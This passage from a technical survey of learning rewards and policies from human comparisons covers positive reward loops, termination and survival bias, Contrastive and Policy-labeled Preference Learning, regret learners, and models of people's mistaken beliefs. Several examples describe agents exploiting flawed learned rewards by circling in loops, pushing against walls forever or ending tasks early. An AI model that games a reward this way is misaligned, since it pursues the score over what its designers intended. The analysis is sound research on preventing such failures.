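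Fixing the length of a run works only if the agent keeps receiving a score after it reaches the goal. Suppose a run in the corridor always lasts ten steps, and an agent that reaches the goal waits there until the run ends. Waiting has an advantage of 0, so with an offset of +1.5 it scores 1.5 per step. Walking straight to the goal and waiting earns 15 in total, while pushing against the wall for ten steps earns only 5. But if the program gives the agent nothing for waiting, walking straight to the goal earns 4.5, and pushing against the wall seven times first earns 8. The comparisons must therefore include the waiting steps, as in the previous remedy, or the program has to estimate their score without data.

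A fixed length also hides failures that would naturally end a run, such as a robot's fall, so the designer has to make sure the score penalizes them.

### Earlier work on human rewards

Researchers had already encountered reward loops when people trained agents with rewards instead of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes experiments in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. A program learns to predict this feedback and uses the prediction as the agent's reward.

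Most people give more reward than punishment, even to agents that perform badly. Thomaz and Breazeal found this for 16 of 18 trainers in the first quarter of a training session, when agents usually perform worst. In two other studies, with Tetris and a simulated car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone pointed out that an agent may then earn a positive total by repeating a loop, and called this the positive circuits problem.

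They first tested it in a task where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained agents on models of the feedback from 19 trainers, using different discount factors for each model. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. These agents collected more predicted reward than those with low discount factors, but they didn't reach the goal. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and all of them went round in circles.

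These trainers had taught agents that cared only about the next reward, and may have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents in a small maze, and each agent used the same discount factor during training as it did afterwards. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). In 35 of the 42 cases, the learned reward contained at least one loop with a positive total. This included half of the cases in which the trainer had given more punishment than reward.

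We would expect these results if the feedback resembled an advantage function with a positive offset. People reward a good move when they see it, without waiting for the agent to reach the goal, and they are generous on average. An agent with γ = 0 greedily chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback, so their generosity does not harm its performance.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried another solution, in which reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the task. Reaching the goal then no longer cuts off future rewards. With this change, agents performed about equally well with all discount factors below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest success rate.

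Looking ahead also had an advantage over acting greedily. When the researchers blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 still found a way to the goal, while none of the agents with γ below 0.9 did. Human feedback can therefore contain some information about the goal as well as the best action, at least when people train an agent that takes the future into account.

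Making all rewards negative would prevent positive loops, but Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every way of ending the task is good. They later added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. If all rewards are negative and falling into the pit ends the task, an agent can minimize its losses by falling in as soon as possible, like the van that hits the sheep.

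Sending the agent back to the start did not solve the problem for every learning algorithm. An algorithm that mostly updates its estimates for nearby states performed significantly worse than one that updated all states equally. Knox and Stone suspected that positive feedback makes familiar states look better than unexplored ones, whose estimates are still 0, so the agent stays where it is. This matters for large tasks, where updating every state is impossible.

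### Bias in imitation learning

Similar problems occur in adversarial imitation learning, which uses a classifier in the same way as the method of Fu and colleagues. Here the bias can come from the formula that turns the classifier's output D, the probability that a step came from the expert, into a reward. Two common choices are

r = -log(1 - D) and r = log D

The first formula never gives a negative reward, and the second never gives a positive one. With perfect imitation (D = 0.5), the reward for each step is 0.69 under the first formula and -0.69 under the second.

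*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that these methods implicitly give a reward of 0 for everything that happens after a task ends. It also notes that the first formula has worked well in tasks where an agent should survive as long as possible, because it acts as a bonus for every step. But in the corridor, a perfect three-step walk to the goal would earn only 2.08. An agent that wanders unconvincingly, with D = 0.1, earns 0.105 per step and exceeds this total after 20 steps.

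The second formula encourages the agent to end the task quickly, while the first encourages it to prolong the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects termination bias and survival bias. In the paper's experiments, GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method, failed to learn with the second formula when a task could end in several ways.

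*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* learns a reward for the state after the task ends instead of assuming it is 0. This resembles the extra steps that Knox's team later added to its segments. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, the learned reward can still fail if a task has several endings and only some are successes. A single reward for finishing does not distinguish a delivery from a collision. In the version with comparisons, the last real step has its own score, so people can still express which ending they prefer.

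## Learning the policy directly from comparisons

A bias towards or against ending a task arises only when the agent treats the fitted score as a reward. If people judge by regret, the agent can avoid this bias by taking the action with the highest fitted score in each state.

Acting greedily, by choosing the action with the highest score, is easy when there are few actions. But a robot arm has infinitely many actions, because each motor can apply any amount of force. The program must either search for the best action at every step or train a second network, the policy, to choose actions with high scores.

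The fitted score may also not be the optimal advantage of any reward function, because the standard fit doesn't require the highest score in each state to be 0. This doesn't affect the greedy choice if the comparisons are exhaustive, but it can when they are few. Suppose the only comparison from the corridor is that somebody prefers a step right from state 3 to a push against the wall in state 1. A neural network can fit this preference by raising its scores for both actions in state 3, which doesn't help the agent choose between actions in either state. If the highest score in each state had to be 0, the push would need a negative score, so the agent would learn that moving right is better in state 1.

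In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) considered it intractable to enforce this kind of constraint on a large advantage network with continuous actions, so they trained a policy directly on the comparisons instead. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so no separate constraint is needed.

### Replacing the advantage with a probability

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) assumes that the best policy is somewhat random. At each step the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus of -α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s. The bonus is larger for less likely actions. Its average is α times the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's choices are, so a larger α rewards randomness more.

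In each state, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise the average of

Q*(s, a) - α log π(a|s)

where Q* now includes future bonuses. At the best probabilities, this quantity is the same for every action. Otherwise, the agent could gain by moving a little probability from an action with a lower amount to one with a higher amount. The common amount is also the average, which is the state value V*(s). Therefore Q*(s, a) - α log π*(a|s) = V*(s), and

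A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

The table shows both kinds of advantage in the corridor, with α = 0.5.

| State | Action | Ordinary A* | A* with the bonus | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | -0.07 | 86% |
| 1 | left (wall) | -1 | -1.00 | 14% |
| 2 | right | 0 | -0.01 | 98% |
| 2 | left | -2 | -1.93 | 2% |
| 3 | right | 0 | -0.01 | 98% |
| 3 | left | -2 | -1.99 | 2% |

Hejna and colleagues put α log π in place of the advantage in the regret preference model. If σ⁺ is the segment that somebody preferred and σ⁻ the one they rejected, the loss is

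loss(π) = -Σ log logistic( α Σγᵗ log π(σ⁺) - α Σγᵗ log π(σ⁻) )

The outer sum is over comparisons, and the inner sums are over the steps t of each segment. Unlike the models in earlier sections, this one discounts steps within a segment, so researchers must know how much people discount the future. Hejna's team listed this as a limitation.

Without discounting, the two steps right from state 1 total -0.08 and the two steps left from state 3 total -3.92. Like the ordinary regret model, the model therefore predicts that 98% of people prefer the walk towards the goal.

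To reduce the loss, the program makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. This is supervised learning, like training an image classifier, and it works on recordings of any policy's behaviour. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula without discounting, but derives it from how likely the policy is to choose all the actions in a run. A later section covers direct preference optimization, a closely related method popular for language models, along with regret methods such as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026).

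### What the loss determines

The standard fit allows us to add a constant to every score when segments have equal length. CPL does not. With α = 0.5, adding 1.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by e³, or about 20, so the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. In terms of advantages, the constraint is

Σ exp( A(s, a) / α ) = 1

with the sum over the actions in state s. As α approaches 0, the best action dominates the sum, and the constraint becomes the familiar condition that the highest advantage is 0.

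Hejna and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons from people who follow this regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy. This works because when two segments differ only in their last action, how often people prefer each one determines the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities. Repeating this for every action in a state gives all the differences there, and only one set of probabilities has those differences and sums to 1. If a state occurs only at the start of segments, we can vary the first action in the same way.

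The theorem depends on how people judge segments. If they judge corridor segments by partial return, they have no preference between segments of equal length. A policy that chooses left and right with equal probability fits their answers perfectly, so the agent moves at random. A two-stage method could at least learn that every step has the same reward, and with the right offset it would reach the goal.

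Smaller departures from the regret model can also distort the policy CPL learns. In the delivery study, people favoured segments that took place in good positions. Someone who does this in the corridor prefers a step right from state 3 to a step right from state 1, although both are optimal. CPL can fit this preference only by making the step from state 1 less likely, which makes the push against the wall more likely. An unconstrained score could fit it by being higher for both actions in state 3.

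Because of the entropy bonus, the model also predicts that people prefer an optimal step in a state with one good action to an optimal step in a state with many equally good ones. People have no obvious reason to judge this way, though the effect is small if α is small. For example, if a state has 100 equally good actions, the best policy chooses each with probability 0.01, and each has an advantage of -4.6α.

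Hejna's team also proved that, with any amount of data, CPL learns a consistent advantage function, meaning one that is the optimal advantage for some reward function. This is because the learned policy π is optimal when the reward is α log π. An agent that follows π then receives a reward and an entropy bonus that cancel at every step, for a total of 0, while any other policy has a negative expected total. The guarantee is modest because it applies to every policy, including bad ones. It rules out advantage functions that no reward could produce, but doesn't show that the learned policy is optimal for the reward people had in mind.

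With limited data, the loss is convex but not strictly convex, so many policies can share the lowest loss. Hejna and colleagues gave an example with one state and three actions, in which people compare only the first two actions and choose each half the time. Action probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit these answers perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second policy usually takes the third action, which appears in none of the comparisons.

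To discourage this, the team multiplied the total for the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss per comparison rises from 0.69 for both policies to 0.88 for the first and 1.43 for the second. The change favours policies that give high probability to actions in the data. In most experiments, the team also trained the policy to imitate all the recorded behaviour before training it on the comparisons, which helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

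### Experiments with a simulated robot arm

The main experiments of 2023 used six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. For each task, the researchers recorded 2,500 runs of a policy that succeeded about half the time and cut the runs into segments of 64 steps. A program that had learned to succeed every time estimated the regret of each segment and generated preferences from these estimates. The preferences therefore followed the kind of model that CPL assumes.

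The dense datasets had 2,500 segments and a comparison for every pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse datasets had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons. The team compared CPL with these methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones.
- P-IQL fits a score with the standard procedure and uses it as the reward for an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recordings.
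- PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that also received a learned reward, but collected 3.84 million additional steps of experience.
- Another baseline imitates only the best runs according to the true reward.

Because the preferences followed regret, P-IQL used an estimate of the optimal advantage as a reward, which Hejna and colleagues expected to help it.

CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The team reports this result for the denser data in its introduction but for the sparser data in its results section, where it adds that CPL did even better with dense comparisons. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, despite having extra experience. When the policies had to work from camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one when the data was dense, and the two performed similarly on most tasks when it was sparse.

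CPL also took less time than P-IQL to train from images, 10.2 hours compared with 16.5. It had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL, because P-IQL has to train a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

CPL's better results with dense data may come partly from tuning. The team chose the settings for all methods using 10,000 comparisons and kept them when it added more. In one task, P-IQL's reward network fitted the smaller dataset almost perfectly, but its fit was worse on a dataset eight times as large. Different settings might have helped P-IQL.

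The team also tested CPL on human comparisons for two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. Kim and colleagues, who proposed the Preference Transformer method, had collected these comparisons. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so the team trained a separate network to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs.

| Dataset | Human comparisons | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
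|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three datasets and much lower on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suggested that the answers in the fourth did not follow regret, because one person had given them all using rules planned in advance. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing how well the two preference models fit the answers.

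A later test with human judgements also favoured CPL over a two-stage method. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) asked people to judge simulated driving at an intersection and in a U-turn. On average, 77% of the behaviour that CPL produced was safe, compared with 63% for a method that first learned a reward and a cost for unsafe behaviour. CPL also completed the tasks slightly better. The paper's method, which adds a safety constraint to CPL, reached 85% safe behaviour. The evaluation was small, with 10 runs per method across three random seeds. CPL also learned from people's overall preferences, while the other methods used separate judgements of progress and safety, so CPL's advantage over the two-stage method may not come from skipping the reward-learning step.

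### Poor policies and bad luck

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argued that CPL misinterprets segments from poor policies. The optimal advantage rates an action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, even if the policy that produced the segment would not. Cho and colleagues defined regret by what that policy, π, is expected to achieve:

regret(s, a) = V*(s) - Qπ(s, a)

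Here Qπ is the expected return from taking action a and then following π. Suppose an agent in the corridor always moves right from state 2 but moves left half the time from state 3. On average, it moves left from state 3 once before reaching the goal, which adds two steps. If we ignore the entropy bonus, its step right from state 2 has an optimal advantage of 0 but a regret of 2 under the new definition.

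The team called the resulting problem likelihood mismatch. In its example, an agent can pass through one of two states. An optimal policy does best through the first, scoring 20, while a poor policy does best through the second, scoring 10. Comparisons of the optimal policy's behaviour therefore favour the first state, and comparisons of the poor policy's behaviour favour the second. A learner that assumes the same optimal policy produced all the behaviour has to attribute this contradiction to chance in the environment rather than to the poor policy, and may conclude that the second state is better.

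Whether this is a problem depends on what people judge. If they rate an action by what an optimal agent could do next, CPL can learn from segments produced by any policy, because it makes no difference who took the action. The objection applies if they rate an action by what they expect this particular agent to do next. *SP3O* makes an assumption similar to the second one, because people may not know the optimal policy but can often guess how the behaviour they are watching will continue. The method needs new comparisons throughout training. In its robot experiments, a simulated rater answered 50 times for each pair. Its main experiments do not include CPL or Cho's method.

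The new definition also counts some mistakes more than once. If the agent above walks from state 1 to state 3, both steps have a regret of 2 because of the same expected mistake in state 3. The segment's total is 4, although the mistake lowers the agent's expected return by only 2.

Cho and colleagues' remedy, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), labels each segment with the policy that produced it. They proved that with the entropy bonus

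-regret(s, a) = α( log π*(a|s) - D )

D measures how much the labelled policy is expected to differ from the optimal one in the states it visits afterwards. If the labelled policy is optimal, D is 0 and the formula reduces to CPL's.

Computing D exactly would require simulating the labelled policy from every step. The team instead estimated it from the next L steps in the segment, so that step t has the score

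α( log π(aₜ|sₜ) + (1/L) Σ ( log π(aₜ₊ᵢ|sₜ₊ᵢ) - log πᵇ(aₜ₊ᵢ|sₜ₊ᵢ) ) )

The sum runs from i = 1 to L, π is the policy in training, and πᵇ is the labelled policy. If the policy that produced a segment is unknown, the program treats it as always taking the recorded actions, so πᵇ is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

The team tested PPL on the same six robot-arm tasks with two new sets of recordings. One set came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and the other came from a mixture of that policy and one that succeeded 20% of the time. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks.

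| Recordings | Comparisons | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | Dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy | Sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Two policies | Dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Two policies | Sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL had the highest average in every row, although P-IQL beat it in 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. CPL did worse on average than imitating the preferred segments, and P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24. Using an estimated advantage as a reward worked better here than learning the policy directly with CPL, which seriously qualifies the 2023 results.

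Cho's team obtained results similar to the published ones for CPL on Hejna's original data, so the difference was not a failure to reproduce CPL. The exception was one task, where CPL succeeded 45% of the time with dense data instead of 61%. PPL and CPL performed about equally well on the original data. The new recordings continued after the arm had succeeded, whereas Hejna's team had cut theirs off. The preferences may also have been noisier, because Cho's team did not use the new recordings to retrain the program that generated the preferences.

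These results support PPL as a training method more strongly than they support likelihood mismatch as the reason CPL did poorly. As in the 2023 experiments, a program that had learned to succeed every time generated the preferences, so the preferences apparently reflected regret relative to nearly optimal behaviour, whichever policy had produced the segment.

A further test supports this. When the team replaced the true policy labels with the assumption that each policy always takes the recorded actions, PPL did only slightly worse on recordings from one policy. Under that assumption, the score contains no information about the policy and differs from CPL's only in that later steps in a segment count up to twice as much. Most of the improvement over CPL on these recordings must therefore come from something other than the policy labels. With two policies, removing the true labels had a much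 larger effect, which suggests that they help when the data is mixed.

Labels are easy to obtain if a program collects comparisons while it trains, because it can record which policy produced each segment. Cho and colleagues tried this on five tasks, and their method matched PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward, with 8.8% of its parameters. The results depended strongly on which segments they compared.

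### What remains without a reward

A policy trained in this way shows how likely an action is, but not why. In the corridor, the log-probabilities give a step left from state 2 an advantage of -1.93. This number combines the reward for the step with the loss from having to come back, and a designer can't separate the two from the policy alone. If the policy rarely sends a delivery van down a certain road, the designer can't tell whether that road carries a penalty or another route is just shorter. With a reward function, the designer could look up the penalty and correct it.

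Cho and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. They are all the functions of the form

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + β(s) - γE( β(s′) )

where β can assign any number to each state. This is potential-based shaping, with -β as the potential. Setting β to 0 gives a reward that we can calculate from the policy, but it is the optimal advantage function again, which can fail when the environment changes. Only setting β to the true state values recovers the original reward, and the policy does not contain these values.

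If the corridor's goal moves, there is no reward from which to plan a new route, so people would have to make new comparisons. A two-stage method with the standard fit would also have this problem if people judged by regret. Skipping the reward is therefore a disadvantage only compared with methods that separate the reward from the state values.

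## Recovering the reward itself

Many rewards share the same optimal advantages, so regret-based comparisons alone can't recover the true one. A designer can supply the missing information by restricting the form of the reward. Suppose we know that every step in the corridor has the same reward. A push against the wall starts and ends in state 1, so the state values cancel and its reward equals its advantage, -1. Every other step must then have a reward of -1 too. Comparisons from several environments, discussed earlier, can also narrow the set of possible rewards.

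This calculation works only if the program has information about where each action leads, such as that a push returns the agent to state 1. It also works only if people judged by regret.

### Calculating regret from a candidate reward

In 2022, Knox and colleagues built a learner of this kind for the delivery task. Their program adjusts a reward, calculates the regret of every segment under that reward, and compares the resulting predictions with people's answers.

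Planning again after every adjustment to find the new V* and Q* would be slow, so the team approximated them with successor features, a technique that Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works as follows:

1. The designer describes each step by a few features, such as whether the van drives onto brick or a coin. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the program has to learn the weights.
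2. The program collects a set of policies. It draws random weights, finds the best policy for them, and keeps the policy if it is new. It stops after 300 draws in a row produce nothing new.
3. For each policy, the program calculates how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect from each state and action onwards. These totals are the successor features.
4. For any candidate weights, multiplying the successor features by the weights gives the value of each policy. The program uses the highest value in each state as an estimate of V*, and does the same for each action to estimate Q*.
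5. The program calculates the regret of each segment from these estimates, measures the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the weights. It then repeats the last two steps.

For example, suppose from a certain cell one policy reaches the destination in three steps without passing a coin, and another takes five steps and passes one coin. With weights of -1 per step and +1 per coin, the policies are worth -3 and -4, leaving out the delivery, so the program estimates V* as -3. If it then tries a weight of +3 per coin, the policies are worth -3 and -2, so the second route becomes the best and the estimate rises to -2 without the program planning again.

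The set of policies limits how accurate the estimates can be. If none of the policies is optimal for a candidate reward, the estimate of V* is too low, and the estimated regret of a good action can even be negative. On the delivery map, the program kept the policies of 70 random rewards. The team deleted any policy that was also optimal under the true reward, because nobody would have that policy in advance in a real application.

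### Results with programs and people

The team compared the regret learner with a partial return learner on 100 random delivery grids. A program generated the comparisons for each learner using the preference model that learner assumes, so the test measured how well each model would work if people followed it perfectly. The table shows how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour, defined as a score above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

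| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 41% |
| 10 | 66% | 52% |
| 30 | 83% | 73% |
| 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 300 | 97% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 91% |

Knox's team did not specify whether these counts come from answers with or without errors, but the regret learner did better at every size in both cases. The difference was significant except with three comparisons.

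In a set of smaller grids, some cells gave either a prize or a loss with equal probability. The regret learner reached near-optimal behaviour in every grid. The partial return learner failed in all ten grids with a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, whether or not the answers contained errors. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, it failed only when the answers had no errors. This fits the earlier finding that the partial return learner needs errors in people's answers to infer how large the rewards are.

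Each learner was also trained on comparisons generated by the other's preference model. Both did worse, but the regret learner's performance dropped more than the partial return learner's. A regret learner may therefore be a riskier choice when nobody knows how people make these comparisons.

The first round of the delivery study supplied 1,437 of the 1,812 human comparisons. With only these, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial return learner scored -12.7, far worse than random behaviour. The two segments in each pair had the same number of steps before the end of the task, so the answers contained no information about the constant offset.

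Knox and his co-authors then collected a second round of comparisons only to help the partial return learner. In some pairs, only one segment ended the task. In others, both did, but at different times. With these pairs added, the partial return learner also behaved near-optimally when trained on the full dataset. When the team removed only the pairs with segments that ended early, that learner's score fell back to -12.7. The failure therefore came from missing information about the offset. The regret learner never needed the extra pairs.

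With about 180 or more comparisons from the combined data, both learners always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret learner's usually scored slightly higher. With about 90 or fewer, the regret learner succeeded more often. These are good results for regret, but both learners knew the map and had to find only six weights.

### Why the method is hard to scale

In a large task, it is hard to know which policies to collect. The designer also needs features that can express the reward, and in many tasks nobody can list them. Even on the small grids, the regret learner was slower than the standard fit, and its loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the team kept the weights with the lowest loss.

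Knox and colleagues suggested some remedies. The program could add the best policy for its current reward to the set as it learns, and it could take its features from the last hidden layer of a neural network trained with the standard fit. They were optimistic because inverse reinforcement learning at first also required planning again for each candidate reward, and researchers have since made much progress on that problem.

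Regret-based learning has scaled further without recovering the reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes CPL as a scalable algorithm for regret-based learning, but CPL produces a policy rather than a reward.

### When people misunderstand the environment

Even a perfect regret learner can recover the wrong reward if people have false beliefs about the environment. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy made this objection in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, using a grid where a robot should reach a treasure quickly. We can simplify it to a row of five cells with the treasure in cell 5. Each step has a reward of -1, and the task ends at the treasure. The robot starts in cell 2, and people compare one step left with two steps right.

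Some people correctly think that the row ends at a wall on the left. Others wrongly think that it wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 appears in cell 5.

| | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | -1 | -2 |
| Expected afterwards, with a wall | -4 | -1 |
| Total, with a wall | -5 | -3 |
| Expected afterwards, if the row wraps around | -1 | -1 |
| Total, if the row wraps around | -2 | -3 |

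People who know about the wall prefer two steps right, and people who think the row wraps around prefer one step left. The partial return model predicts that everybody prefers one step left, whatever they believe.

Suppose that people who think the row wraps around judge by regret. For them, moving left from cell 1 is optimal, so its advantage is 0. The learner uses the true dynamics, in which this step pushes the robot against the wall and leaves it in cell 1. The state values before and after the step therefore cancel, and the learner assigns the push a reward of 0 instead of -1. A robot that follows the learned advantages pushes against the wall forever. This is the same failure as with the blocked door in an earlier section, although here the environment has not changed and only the people are mistaken about it.

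Marklund and Van Roy also pointed out that people often can't recognise the best behaviour, because one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions people can't make well.

### Separating the reward from the forecast

Marklund and Van Roy proposed that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate V of what will follow the last state:

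P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( Σr(σ₁) + V(end₁) - Σr(σ₂) - V(end₂) )

The totals in the table above are bootstrapped returns. V doesn't have to be correct, and the program learns both V and the reward from the comparisons.

Pairs of segments that end in the same cell reveal the reward, because V cancels. If one segment reaches cell 3 in one step and another reaches it in two, people prefer the shorter one with probability logistic(1), or 0.73, whatever they expect to happen next. Once the reward is known, pairs that end in different cells reveal V. People who think the row wraps around have no preference between a step that ends in cell 1 and a step that ends in cell 4, while people who know about the wall choose the step to cell 4 with probability logistic(3), or 0.95. The program should therefore learn the same reward from both groups but a different V from each.

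Their alignment theorem gives general conditions for this. It concerns a person's preferences over segments, which researchers can observe, and over complete futures, which express the person's goals. Here a future never ends and may involve chance. The theorem has two axioms:

- A reward function describes the person's preferences over futures. The person prefers the future with the higher expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1.
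- The person imagines one policy and one set of transition probabilities that govern what follows any segment. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that it leads to. The segment can affect the imagined future only temporarily, so its last state doesn't change how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

Under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V describes the person's preferences over segments. In every such pair, r also describes their preferences over futures, even if the policy and transitions they imagine are completely wrong.

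The proof of the first part uses the long-run average reward, which is the same after every segment because segments have only temporary effects. Subtracting this average from every reward keeps the expected total finite even over an endless future. This total is the sum of the adjusted rewards within the segment plus V, which depends only on the segment's last state.

The second part compares segments that end in the same state. Suppose the best step has a reward of 1, the worst has 0, and another step has 0.7. Repeating that step 100 times is better than a mixture of 60 best and 40 worst steps, but worse than a mixture of 80 best and 20 worst. These comparisons place its reward between 0.6 and 0.8, and longer segments can narrow that range as much as we like. Two rewards that fit the same preferences can therefore differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor.

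The argument works even if people never make errors, and it doesn't require them to compare gambles. This seems more optimistic than Skalse et al.'s result that error-free comparisons sometimes determine only the order of the rewards. The likely reason is that Marklund and Van Roy count any sequence of states and actions as a segment, including sequences the environment can't produce. We can't combine steps so freely in real clips. If people make logistic errors, though, short segments can be enough to recover the reward.

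The constant still depends on people's beliefs, because the theorem recovers the reward minus the average they imagine. The constant is harmless if the task never ends, because it applies to every step. If the task ends, the program must also apply the constant to the steps after the end. Otherwise, the constant creates the bias towards or against ending the task described earlier.

### How much data the fit needs

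Fitting the bootstrapped return is much simpler than the method with successor features. The program stores r and V in tables or neural networks and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. It doesn't need a map or a set of policies.

Marklund and Van Roy tested it on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, where the reward was 1 per step, and stay there. The reward was 0 in every other cell. One person knew the robot couldn't pass through the walls, while the other thought the grid wrapped around and so considered every corner a good place to be. Each person compared random three-step segments according to the logistic formula.

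The program recovered the shared reward from either person's answers, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with the learned rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. That is about eight times as many comparisons as in the whole delivery study, for a grid of only 25 cells. Marklund and Van Roy had made the problem harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same cell.

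Multiplying V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning significantly. When V differs greatly between two segments, the reward has little effect on which one people choose. If V is equal for both segments, an extra reward of 1 raises the probability of choosing a segment from 50% to 73%. If V is already 8 higher for that segment, the same reward raises the probability only from 99.97% to 99.99%. When all segments ended in the same cell, V no longer mattered and the program learned faster.

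Short clips from long tasks are likely to have this problem, since most of what matters happens after the clip. Researchers could choose pairs of clips that end in the same state, but this is hard in environments where exact states rarely recur.

### Which model suits which people

The table shows when, according to Marklund and Van Roy, unlimited comparisons lead to a reward that matches people's goals. "Advantage" means the program infers a reward from summed advantages, as the regret learner does. When people judge by advantage, the analysis assumes the program has an accurate model of the environment.

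| How people judge | Fit partial return | Fit advantage | Fit bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes, in the same environment | Yes, in the same environment | Yes, in the same environment |
| Advantage, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped return model works for people who judge by partial return because it can set V to 0, but the partial return model doesn't work for people who judge by bootstrapped return. Suppose one clip shows an action with a reward of 0 that leads to a state worth 1, and another shows an action with a reward of 0.5 that leads to a state worth -1. The totals are 1 and -0.5, so people choose the first clip 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough, a program that fits partial return gives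 the first action the higher reward. The reward it learns therefore depends on which pairs people see, even if they forecast the future correctly.

But if people judge by advantage, the bootstrapped return model has no special protection against false beliefs. The program can fit their answers perfectly by using their advantages as the reward and setting V to 0, in which case the robot again pushes against the wrong wall.

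It therefore matters whether people take account of where a segment starts. The regret model subtracts the full value of the start state, and the bootstrapped return model ignores it. In the delivery study, people gave the start state's value about half the weight that regret predicts. Knox and colleagues also fitted the human comparisons with the partial return plus the optimal value of the last state, which is the bootstrapped return for somebody who forecasts correctly. The regret learner did at least as well at every training set size. They did not test a separately learned V.

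Marklund and Van Roy noted that their model could easily include another function for the start state. But in a deterministic task, this would bring back the ambiguity between rewards and advantages. If people judge by regret, a program could fit their answers with the true reward, V* for the end state and -V* for the start state. It could fit them equally well with A* as the reward and 0 for both functions, and no comparison of possible segments would distinguish the two.

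Leaving out the extra function doesn't help recover the reward if both segments in every pair start in the same state. We can then add any potential-based shaping to the reward and subtract the potential from V. Each segment's total changes only by the potential of its start state, which cancels when the two segments are compared. Some pairs therefore need segments with different start states, but then it matters how much weight people give those states.

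Researchers can avoid the disagreement among the three models by showing people pairs of segments that share both their first and last states. In a deterministic task, all three models then predict that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, so researchers don't need to know which model people follow or what people believe about the future. These pairs determine the reward at best up to potential-based shaping.

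The axioms also exclude some ordinary beliefs. Someone might think that a rough landing damages a robot permanently and lowers the reward at every later step. This person expects the segment to have a lasting effect on the average reward, so no finite V can describe their forecast. The axioms don't allow people to learn about the environment from the clips they watch either, because the imagined transitions are fixed. Marklund and Van Roy suggested an extension for people who are uncertain and revise their beliefs.

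Combining answers from several people is also a practical problem. V has to contain everything a person expects about the environment and the agent, so people with different expectations need different versions of V. The two simulated people had separate datasets. With real people, a program could use one reward for everyone and fit a separate V for each person, but it would then need enough comparisons from each of them.

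Another approach is to keep a regret-based model and explicitly estimate people's beliefs. Ze Gong and Yu Zhang proposed such a method in 2020, which infers both the reward and people's beliefs about how the environment works.

### Beliefs about the agent

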